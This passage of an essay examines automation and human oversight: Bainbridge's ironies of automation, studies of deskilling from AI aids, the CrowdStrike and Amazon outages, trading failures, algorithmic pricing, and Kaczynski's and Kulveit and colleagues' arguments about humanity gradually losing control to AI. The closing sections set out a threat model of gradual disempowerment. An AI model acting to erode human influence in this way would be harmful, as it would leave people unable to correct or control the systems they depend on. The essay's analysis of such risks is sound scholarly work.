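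Much of this work takes place outside the countries whose residents use the software. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI filter. TikTok has said that more than 40,000 people work on keeping its platform safe. Nobody has a reliable count of labellers. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work of all kinds, but most of them did work other than labelling.

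A count of American jobs therefore leaves out many people who tend machines for Americans. It also leaves out foreign factory workers who make goods for America, and parents and other relatives who provide unpaid care.

The labellers are more like Marx's mill hands than his engineers. A software company needs thousands of them but can easily replace any one, and their contracts often give them no say over how fast they work or what material they label. They are subordinate to the firms that hire them, not to the filter.

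### Bainbridge's ironies

Electricity dispatchers belong to a third kind of attendant, who mostly watches but steps in when automatic control fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this job is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of industrial plants and also took examples from aircraft.

She began with the designer, who regards human operators as slow and unreliable and tries to remove them. Designers make mistakes too, and operators have to cope with them. Designers also leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and nobody may have thought much about how a person would do them.

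Automation also removes the practice that would prepare operators for those tasks. If a plant has 100 disturbances a year and four crews share them equally, each crew handles 25. If automatic control handles 98 of them, each crew handles an average of one every two years, and it is one that the designers could not automate.

In Bainbridge's account, hand skills fade first. An experienced operator changes the output of a process smoothly, with a few well-timed adjustments. A novice adjusts too much, then corrects too much the other way, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the plant may control it like a novice. Something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, so he needs more skill than usual even though his own has faded. He also cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from his own clumsiness.

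Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has had no such preparation.

Operators who are asked only to watch and call for help may miss a failure. Experiments since the 1940s had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice if an alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

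An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly and a controller opens a valve a little further each hour to keep the pressure steady, the operator sees normal pressure until the valve is fully open and the pressure collapses. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, rather than in a slow decline like the one Forster's characters learned to live with.

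Bainbridge's most serious objection was that companies install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. The person can judge only whether they look acceptable. She called this checking "an impossible task", because human judgment that was not good enough to make the decisions is unlikely to be good enough to check them. Norbert Wiener had wanted people's understanding to keep up with their machines, but Bainbridge argued that proper checking would require the computer to work by methods and at a speed that people could follow, even if that made it less efficient.

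In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, she thought they should practise general strategies rather than memorise responses. If a failure leaves only a few seconds to act, she argued, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

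At one plant Bainbridge knew of, operators switched the process to manual control at night unless a manager was present. She saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Operators who know they can take over have a better job than those who are responsible for the process but unable to run it.

On 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over in the way Bainbridge had described. Ice blocked the speed sensors of their Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, the aircraft lost lift, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One accident cannot show how often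 automation causes such failures. Flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated it, but crews can still be unprepared for the rare cases when they must take over.

### Skills that people lose

In her paper, Bainbridge argued from other people's research and had no measurements of how automation had affected particular operators. To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers need to know how good that person was before.

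In a study published in 2014, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more when automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

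Bainbridge had expected both thinking and handling skills to fade, and the results support her more on thinking than on handling. But the study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, some of whom may never have been much better at navigating without a map. Sixteen pilots are also too few to show how common the problem is.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a program that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports results only from examinations done without the program, before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). If nothing else had changed, about 60 more patients in every thousand would have left with an undetected adenoma.

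Other things may have changed between the two periods, though. The doctors treated different patients, and there was no comparison group of doctors who carried on without the program. The clinics were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations including those that used AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Sánchez considers the finding a signal that needs further testing.

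A Norwegian trial tested the same question from 2021 to 2025 and found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a detection program, then with one, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

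| | Before the program | While using it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in how often the less experienced doctors found such growths between the first period and the last, after adjusting for differences such as how many patients had inflammatory bowel disease. The unadjusted figures suggest that these doctors kept more than half of their gain, but in the last period they saw fewer patients with the disease, in whom the doctors found fewer growths. The program had helped these doctors while it was on, but it had neither taught them to find more growths nor made them worse.

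For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a true rate of about 23% to 31% after the program was removed. That range allows for a modest loss, but not quite for one as large as in Poland. However, the two studies counted different growths, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period. The Norwegian trial was larger and followed each doctor through all three periods, so it gives good reason to doubt that a few months with such a program reliably damages skill, though it cannot rule out a loss after ten years.

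A clinic might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in exchange for finding more disease. Sánchez describes a trial in which a detection program raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

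Whether adopting an aid is worthwhile depends partly on how often it is available. Suppose doctors find growths in 28% of patients before an aid arrives, in 34% with it, and in only 22% without it once they are used to it. If the aid works for nine examinations in ten, they find growths in 32.8% of patients, more than before. If it works for fewer than half, they find fewer than before. In either case, patients examined when the aid is broken are less likely to have their growths found than they would have been before it arrived.

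People supervising an automated aid may not catch its errors. Sánchez cites small or simulated studies in which mammogram readers became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion, and bad advice misled even doctors trained to use AI. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. This was a single trial with written cases and an old model, but its result fits Bainbridge's doubt about asking people to improve on a system that outperforms them.

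### Skills that people never learn

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The Polish doctors had trained without AI, but people who start with an aid may have no earlier skill to lose, so researchers have to compare these people with others who learned without it.

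In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practise mathematics in class under three conditions. One group had only their books and notes. Another could also use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version with teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutoring version by 127%.

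Then all the students took an exam without help. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. Many had asked it for answers, and they did not think they had learned any less. Students with the tutoring version did about as well as those with only books. The experiment covered four sessions in one school, so it does not show the effects over years of schooling. But because classes were assigned at random, it is stronger evidence than the Polish comparison that how people used the aid caused the difference.

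Programmers can have the same problem. In a study that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half could consult an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Using AI saved about two minutes, but that difference could be due to chance.

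The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check AI-written code. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored much better than those who let it write everything. But the programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able. The quiz also tested only what they remembered from about an hour's work. A programmer who used the library every day might catch up, or might never need to understand it as long as the assistant kept working.

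Some aids do leave people more capable. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents at a software company that introduced an AI system to suggest replies. During outages, agents who had used the system for some time still dealt with customers faster than they had before it arrived, and the gain was larger for those who had followed its suggestions closely. They seem to have learned from the suggestions.

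Professional Go players also improved after a computer beat one of the world's best in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021, and found that the quality of human decisions changed little for decades and then rose. The players trained with programs but had to compete without them, so they had good reason to understand what the programs showed them. Employers seldom test office workers this way. They judge them on work done with automated aids, and practising without the aids seems like a waste of time until the aids fail.

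### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

An outage shows what people would lose in the short term without a system. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. CrowdStrike's program expected 20 pieces of information, but the update made it look for a twenty-first. The program read memory it should not have, and the computer crashed. Because the program started along with Windows, many computers crashed again each time somebody turned them on.

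CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But large organisations buy this kind of protection, so the failures were concentrated in airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters.

CrowdStrike could not repair most of the crashed computers remotely. Somebody usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file, and often had to find a long key to unlock the disk first. Delta Air Lines said its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. At ten minutes each, that would take 200 technicians more than 33 hours. CrowdStrike's chief executive said on 25 July that 97% of installations of the affected kind were running again. Recovery had taken days because people had to repair the computers by hand, and the affected organisations were all competing for the same technicians.

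Paper worked well where it had to replace only one step. Airline staff in India, for example, wrote boarding passes by hand. Many family doctors in England lost their appointment and records system. They could still see patients, taking notes and writing prescriptions by hand, but they could not easily check a patient's history and had to type up their notes later.

Paper was little use for tasks so large that staff had long since handed them over to computers. Airlines around the world cancelled more than 5,000 flights on the first day. Most recovered over the weekend, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its aircraft could fly, but its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the number of changes. A clerk can write out a boarding pass by hand, but matching thousands of displaced pilots and cabin crew with flights, while respecting limits on their working hours,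 is far harder. Microsoft blamed Delta's old computer systems, while Delta blamed CrowdStrike and sued it.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals whose internet connections they monitored. More than 200 of the affected services, including access to health records, directly involved patients. Most of the disrupted services returned within six hours. The researchers observed the services from outside, so they could not tell whether any patient was harmed. CrowdStrike disputed their findings.

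Companies that bought CrowdStrike's program could delay new versions of it, but not the frequent small updates that set which attacks it looked for. CrowdStrike sent these out quickly because hackers also work quickly. After the failure, it began releasing them in stages and let customers choose when to install them. This gave customers more control, though they depended on CrowdStrike as much as before. A hospital that delays an update may be exposed to a new attack for longer, so it still has to weigh that risk against the risk of a faulty update.

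### Amazon's cloud failure of October 2025

Many organisations now rent space on computers owned by a few large companies, an arrangement known as the cloud, instead of maintaining their own. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, an error in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia interrupted services around the world for about 15 hours.

Programs found one of Amazon's main databases through a directory that works like a phone book. Amazon had automated the updating of this directory, with several copies of the updating program running independently in case one failed. One copy fell behind and replaced a newer set of addresses, which another copy had installed, with its own older set. The other copy then deleted the older set as out of date, which left the directory with no addresses for the database. The automatic system could not correct this, and engineers restored the entry by hand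 after about two and a half hours.

The outage continued after the repair. The system that started new rented computers had lost its connections to the machines it managed, and trying to reconnect overloaded it so badly that it made no progress. Amazon said afterwards that it had no established procedure for recovering from this, so its engineers had to work one out. They slowed the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Bainbridge had predicted that people would be left to deal with the faults nobody had foreseen, and here the engineers had enough skill and access to fix the problem. Amazon then switched off the automatic updating worldwide until it could correct the flaw.

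The failure interrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, the payment app Venmo, the game Roblox and many other services. Customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain who could not open its app still had cards, cash and branches. Some owners of a heated mattress could not change its temperature because its controls relied on Amazon's computers. The maker soon added a way to control it directly from a nearby phone.

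A business can protect itself from outages by keeping a second copy of its services in another region or with another company, but the copy costs money every day, and competitors may not keep one. An online shop that makes $2,000 an hour would lose $30,000 in a 15-hour outage. If a second copy costs $50,000 a year, the owner saves $20,000 a year by going without it, even with one such outage every year. A rival who pays for the copy has to charge more or earn less.

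The owner's calculation doesn't account for other shops failing at the same time. Customers lose very little when one shop's website fails, because they can buy from another. But if most shops have made the same calculation and rent from the same data centres, a failure there can take down all their websites at once. This is a nuisance for someone buying shoes, but a customer who needs medicine that day may have to find a pharmacy branch where someone can still check a prescription and take cash.

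## Automated markets: competing through machines, and Hayek's defence of submission

A market can lead people to a result that none of them planned, such as so many online shops renting computers in the same few data centres. The market may therefore itself be a system that people serve. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek accepted that people submit to the market and argued that they should.

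### Hayek's case for submission

No single person knows all the facts an economy depends on. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which of his machines are idle. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that a planning office could never gather enough of this knowledge, because it changes every day and much of it disappears when officials turn it into statistics.

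Prices let people respond to events they know nothing about. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because a source of supply has disappeared or because somebody has found a new use for it. Suppose the supply falls from 100 tonnes a month to 80. The price rises until buyers cut their use by 20 tonnes. A toy maker switches easily to plastic, while a solder maker with no good substitute keeps buying tin at the higher price. Neither needs to know why tin is scarce. Hayek compared producers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials, and thought it "more than a metaphor" to call the price system a kind of machinery.

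The mill workers Marx described also responded to a machine they did not direct, and he thought this degraded them. Hayek thought it was an advantage that people needed to know so little, because it allowed tens of thousands of strangers to use less tin without anyone ordering them to.

Hayek had given a political reason for submission a year earlier, in *The Road to Serfdom*. In a passage reprinted in the Intercollegiate Studies Institute's *10 Most Important Paragraphs in The Road to Serfdom by Friedrich Hayek*, he conceded that market forces were impersonal and seemed irrational, but he thought that people in a complex society could escape them only by submitting to the arbitrary power of other people. A toy maker who gives up tin because its price has risen obeys nobody, whereas one who gets tin from a planner depends on how much the planner thinks toys matter compared with other uses.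 Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett, who hold that only agents can dominate, could agree that the price does not dominate the toy maker.

Hayek's two options omit rules, such as the Factory Acts, that bind every competitor and leave everything else to market prices. He did not object to such rules, and wrote in the same book that limits on working hours were fully compatible with competition. His argument is therefore a case against officials trying to run an economy in detail, but not against people changing the terms on which they compete.

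### Whose wants prices register

The strongest reply to Hayek is that prices reflect only the wants that people can pay for. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in his 1948 textbook that a rich man's dog might get the milk that a poor child needed to avoid rickets. If the child's parents can pay at most £1 for a bottle and the dog's owner would pay £3, at a price of £2 the dog gets the milk. The market has coordinated correctly by Hayek's standard, and nobody has given an order, but the parents have no more say than if a planner had refused them.

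Amartya Sen, in *Poverty and Famines* (1981), argued that people could starve in this way even when food was not unusually scarce. Roughly three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although Sen estimated that the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Wartime spending had raised rice prices much faster than rural labourers' wages. Some of Sen's critics think the harvest was worse than he believed, and the authorities had also restricted the grain trade, so the market was not the only cause.

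Hayek's remedy for poverty was to leave prices alone and guarantee everyone enough food, shelter and clothing to stay healthy. Poor parents could then outbid the dog's owner for at least some milk, but they would depend on a government's decisions. The protection Hayek saw in markets against other people's will is strongest for those who already have something to sell. In an economy run largely by AI, few people could earn money to bid with, so most might also depend on the government.

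### Racing to a stale price

Hayek included the arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences between places, among the people who do useful work with knowledge of passing circumstances. He also defended traders who gained by knowing more about communications and transport. A merchant who hears first that wheat is expensive in one port and cheap in another can ship it from the second to the first. In financial markets, computers now close such price gaps before a person could notice them.

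Suppose a dealer's computer offers to sell 1,000 shares of a fund at $100.01 each. The fund holds shares in the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms. In Chicago, the price suddenly rises for futures on the same index, which are contracts to trade at a later date. The fund's shares are now worth $100.05, so the dealer's offer is out of date, or "stale". The dealer's computer sends a cancellation, and the computers of six rival firms send orders to buy.

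The exchange processes these messages one at a time. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival gains 4 cents a share, or $40, at the dealer's expense. If all seven computers are equally fast, the dealer loses six races in seven, which costs it an average of about $34 per race. If there is one such race for every 20 ordinary trades, the dealer must earn an extra $1.71 on each ordinary trade to cover the loss, and investors pay this through slightly worse prices.

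A rival whose messages arrive a few millionths of a second sooner can win every time, so the other firms have to match its speed or stop winning. Once they all have, each wins as often as before, but all of them have paid for faster equipment. Firms have laid cables under oceans, built chains of microwave links and rented rooftops beside exchanges so that one computer can reach another sooner. This comes close to a literal case of what Butler described, machines getting people to do their struggling for them, although the firms do it for the $40 and the computers gain nothing from it.

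Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied price gaps between a Chicago futures contract and a New York fund that both follow the S&P 500. The median length of a profitable gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The profit from each gap did not fall, because it depends on how far the price has jumped. Faster equipment decides which firm takes that profit. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one kind of trade was worth about $75 million a year.

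Other races were hard to count, because ordinary exchange records show only the winners. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning shares in 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The 2.2 billion messages included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so the losers could be identified.

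An average of 537 races a day took place in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Light travels about 1.5 kilometres in 5 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the exchange processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived second, because of random delays in the exchange's systems. Races made up about 22% of the trading in these companies' shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

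The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading, the prizes came to 0.0042% of the value traded, or 42p on £10,000 of shares. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that the prizes in share markets worldwide came to about $5 billion a year. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of trading in London, and gave a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

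They also accept the main defence of automated trading, that electronic markets have on the whole made it clearly cheaper to buy and sell shares. Most of the savings seem to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. They probably came from computers replacing people on trading floors, and very little from newer equipment such as rooftop aerials.

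The race therefore shows strong competitive pressure without much subordination. Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about it. The fastest firms are under the most pressure to buy new equipment, but they also collect most of the winnings, and their owners could move their money into another business. Slower dealers have more reason to complain. Firms outside the top six posted about 58% of the offers picked off in races but did only about 20% of the picking off.

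### The flash crash of 2010

Share prices in New York were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Minis, the Chicago futures contracts on the S&P 500. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. The Los Angeles Times (2010) puts the value of the contracts at $4.1 billion. The company left the sale to a program that sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

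This rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But after the first buyers had taken what they wanted, fast-trading firms began passing the same contracts back and forth. The official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, found that in one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. If this kind of trading raised the volume in one minute from 10,000 contracts to 50,000, the selling program would offer 4,500 contracts in the next minute instead of 900, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

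Preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), the American stock-market regulator, show how far prices fell below the previous day's close.

| Time | S&P 500 index | E-Mini futures |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | −1.8% | −1.8% |
| 2:40 p.m. | −4.4% | −4.4% |
| 2:45 to 2:47 p.m. | −8.6% | −9.2% |
| 3:00 p.m. | −4.9% | −5.1% |
| 4:00 p.m. | −3.3% | −3.5% |

The recovery began when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Meanwhile, shares in some companies had sold for a penny each, because the only offers left were ones that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

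James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, called it "a case of sloppy order execution", but the causes may have been more complicated. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders. On either account, people had given the computers bad or misleading instructions, and Arthur Samuel would have blamed those people. But nobody could have understood the problem during those 14 seconds, and Wiener had worried about this kind of delay in human understanding.

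### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, had much longer to intervene and still failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a mistake in updating the firm's software led to a loss of more than $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

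The software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function had used a counter to detect when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not test the function again. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the company's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. The new code used a signal that had once switched on the old function, and that signal still switched it on in the eighth server.

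On the morning of 1 August the eighth server received 212 orders from small investors and filled them over and over. Within about 45 minutes Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as warnings and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up as soon as trading began. Their monitoring screen gave no alarm, did not show the limits on the firm's holdings, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

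The SEC thought a second technician could have prevented the failure by checking the installation. Staff could also have disconnected the system, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do so. Disconnecting it would have stopped legitimate business too, so an engineer who wasn't sure of the cause had some reason to hesitate. Like the operators Bainbridge studied, Knight's engineers had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault as it got worse.

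Competition may have contributed. Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme that the SEC had approved only on 3 July and that started on 1 August, and a broker that was not ready might have lost orders to its rivals. But the deadline does not explain the untested code from 2005, or Knight's response to an accident in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data. The company fixed that fault without asking what else could send out bad orders.

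The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) says the loss nearly bankrupted the firm. Knight merged with a rival the following July.

### Trading halts and batch auctions

A trader who stops selling during a panic may be left with shares that lose value every minute, so few will stop alone. A single exchange cannot easily stop a panic either. The New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in some shares during the flash crash, but other exchanges continued trading them.

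Within weeks, regulators expected the exchanges to propose trading halts for individual shares (Hamilton, 2010), and a trial began that June. A stricter system replaced the trial from 2013. For most of the day, nobody may trade a large company's shares at more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, every American exchange stops trading the shares for five minutes. The SEC made this system permanent in 2019. A separate rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, as covid spread.

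Trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, many of them in funds. Dealers struggled to price a fund when they could not see current prices for the shares it held.

A halt interrupts trading only in an emergency. Budish and colleagues proposed a permanent change that would remove most of the reward for speed. An exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second, then match them all at once at a single price. If the dealer in the earlier example has a stale offer at $100.01, the dealer has until the end of the interval to cancel it. If the cancellation arrives too late, six rivals who all know the shares are worth $100.05 have to outbid one another, and the price ends up close to $100.05. Being 5 microseconds faster helps only if the news arrives in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, which happens about one time in 20,000.

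In a submission to the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batch auctions would probably make small flash crashes less likely, because dealers could safely offer to trade more shares. Investors would wait up to a tenth of a second, which hardly any human would notice.

Even so, exchanges have not widely adopted batch auctions. Regulators had not reached a broad consensus about fast trading by 2021, according to Aquilina and colleagues. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had matched orders every few seconds for years, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Some European exchanges added short auctions alongside their continuous markets. In 2022 the SEC proposed brief auctions for many small investors' orders, mainly to get those investors better prices, but it withdrew the plan in June 2025.

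Exchanges have a reason to resist batch auctions, because they make their money from selling data and speed rather than from trading fees, as Budish explained in a talk summarised by the venture investor a16z crypto. Batch auctions would also take winnings from a few firms that can afford to defend them, while each investor who would gain currently loses too little to campaign for the change. Trading halts may have been easier to agree on because a sudden crash frightens almost everyone who trades.

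### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Machines made share traders compete harder, but software that sets pump prices automatically seems to have made German petrol stations compete less. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied this software, which became widely available in Germany in 2017. They looked at each station's margin, the difference between what it pays for petrol and what it charges.

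Margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% in an early version of the study if both did. If the software had raised margins simply by forecasting demand better, they should also have risen at stations without competitors. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

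Assad and colleagues could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set prices, such as more frequent adjustments. Stations that expected higher margins might have been keener to buy it, so the researchers relied on whether the same brand's other stations had adopted it. This reduces the problem but does not make the study an experiment.

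Fast responses to price cuts can keep prices high even if the owners never speak to each other. Suppose two stations each sell 400 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €40. One cuts its margin to 8 cents and draws enough customers to sell 600 litres, which earns it €48. Once the other station matches the cut, both return to 400 litres and earn only €32. If the rival takes a day to respond, the first station gains €192. If the rival's software responds in five minutes, the first station gains 67 cents and then earns €8 an hour less than before for as long as the lower price lasts, so it is better off leaving its price alone.

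Inspections discouraged cheating on the missile treaty in much the same way, but here the restraint benefits the station owners at the drivers' expense. Where it occurs, it also weakens Hayek's argument. His tin buyers could rely on a rising price as a sign of scarcity, but a driver who buys less petrol because two programs keep the margin high is saving fuel that is no scarcer than before.

Drivers can escape if a station without the software opens nearby, or if the law changes how stations set prices. In 2011, Austria allowed stations to raise prices only at noon but to cut them at any time. Such a rule makes prices easier to compare, but stations can still match a rival's cut within minutes, so they have the same reason not to cut.

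## When machines no longer need people: the argument from 1995 to current AI

Share dealers and petrol stations have handed particular decisions to software. In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), Theodore Kaczynski argued that people might keep doing this, because machines would make better decisions, and "drift into a position of such dependence" that they could no longer take the decisions back. He did not expect people to surrender power deliberately, or machines to seize it. Eventually, he thought, the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

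Kaczynski murdered three people with homemade bombs, which he sent through the post over 17 years. *Manifesto of the Unabomber published*, on the History channel's British website, reports that he injured another 23. The Washington Post explained in a preface to his essay that he had threatened to send another bomb unless a newspaper printed it. His crimes neither support nor refute his argument, so it has to be judged on its reasoning.

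Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across the passage in a book that named its author only on the next page. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he called Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane" but admitted that he saw some merit in this part of the reasoning. When Joy raised the argument with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Samuel Butler's Erewhonians who welcomed machine rule had given much the same answer.

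Kaczynski is most convincing when he argues that people could not turn the machines off, since people who rely on a system for food cannot safely stop it. His account of how they would lose control before that point is less convincing. A patient who could never perform an operation can still compare surgeons' results and choose another surgeon. Similarly, people would have to accept whatever the machines decided only if they lost the ability to judge results or to replace one machine with another.

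Kaczynski also claimed that people who kept some modern technology would have to keep most of it, and he compared humanity to an alcoholic with a barrel of wine. The Amish have been choosing among machines for generations, though they trade with a society that uses the machines they reject. Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial society and accepted that the world's population would fall as a result. If people depend on machines as much as he claimed, a great many of those he said he was freeing would die.

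In the same essay he considered a future in which a tiny human elite keeps control of the machines. Because the elite would no longer need other people's work, it would decide whether they lived or died. Unlike George Eliot's forecast of self-repairing machines, this scenario includes the machines' owners.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kaczynski's passage doesn't explain why people who saw the danger wouldn't hold back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) answers that competitors would replace anyone who held back. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover, as AI comes to do what they do now. The paper sets out the argument in six claims.

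They begin by claiming that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want, but that nothing guarantees this.

Their second claim is that people keep these systems in line by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human labour. A shopper has money to buy coffee mainly because somebody will pay for her labour. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do to them.

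Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence weaken if machines do the work instead. A strike achieves little when the employer has machines that can keep working, and a shopper without wages has less to spend. Suppose a country produces £100 billion a year, of which £60 billion goes to wages and £40 billion to profits, and the government taxes both at 25%. It collects £25 billion, including £15 billion from wages. If it neglects its schools and wages fall by a fifth, it loses £3 billion, or 12% of its revenue. Now suppose AI doubles output to £200 billion but wages shrink to £20 billion. The government collects £50 billion, and the same neglect costs it only £1 billion, or 2%. It could easily afford to look after its citizens but would have much less reason to do so.

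Their fourth claim is that more capable systems will serve existing bad incentives more effectively. If a company makes money by keeping people looking at a screen, such a system will find better ways to do it.

Next they argue that trouble in one system spreads to the others. People who lose their wages might ask the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. They would then depend on the state, while the companies used their profits to influence it. Kulveit and colleagues don't reject such payments, but they warn that each remedy adds to the burden on the institution that provides it.

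They conclude that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably while machines make most of the decisions. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is rich. Joy quotes a similar forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who added that governments could tax the robot industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

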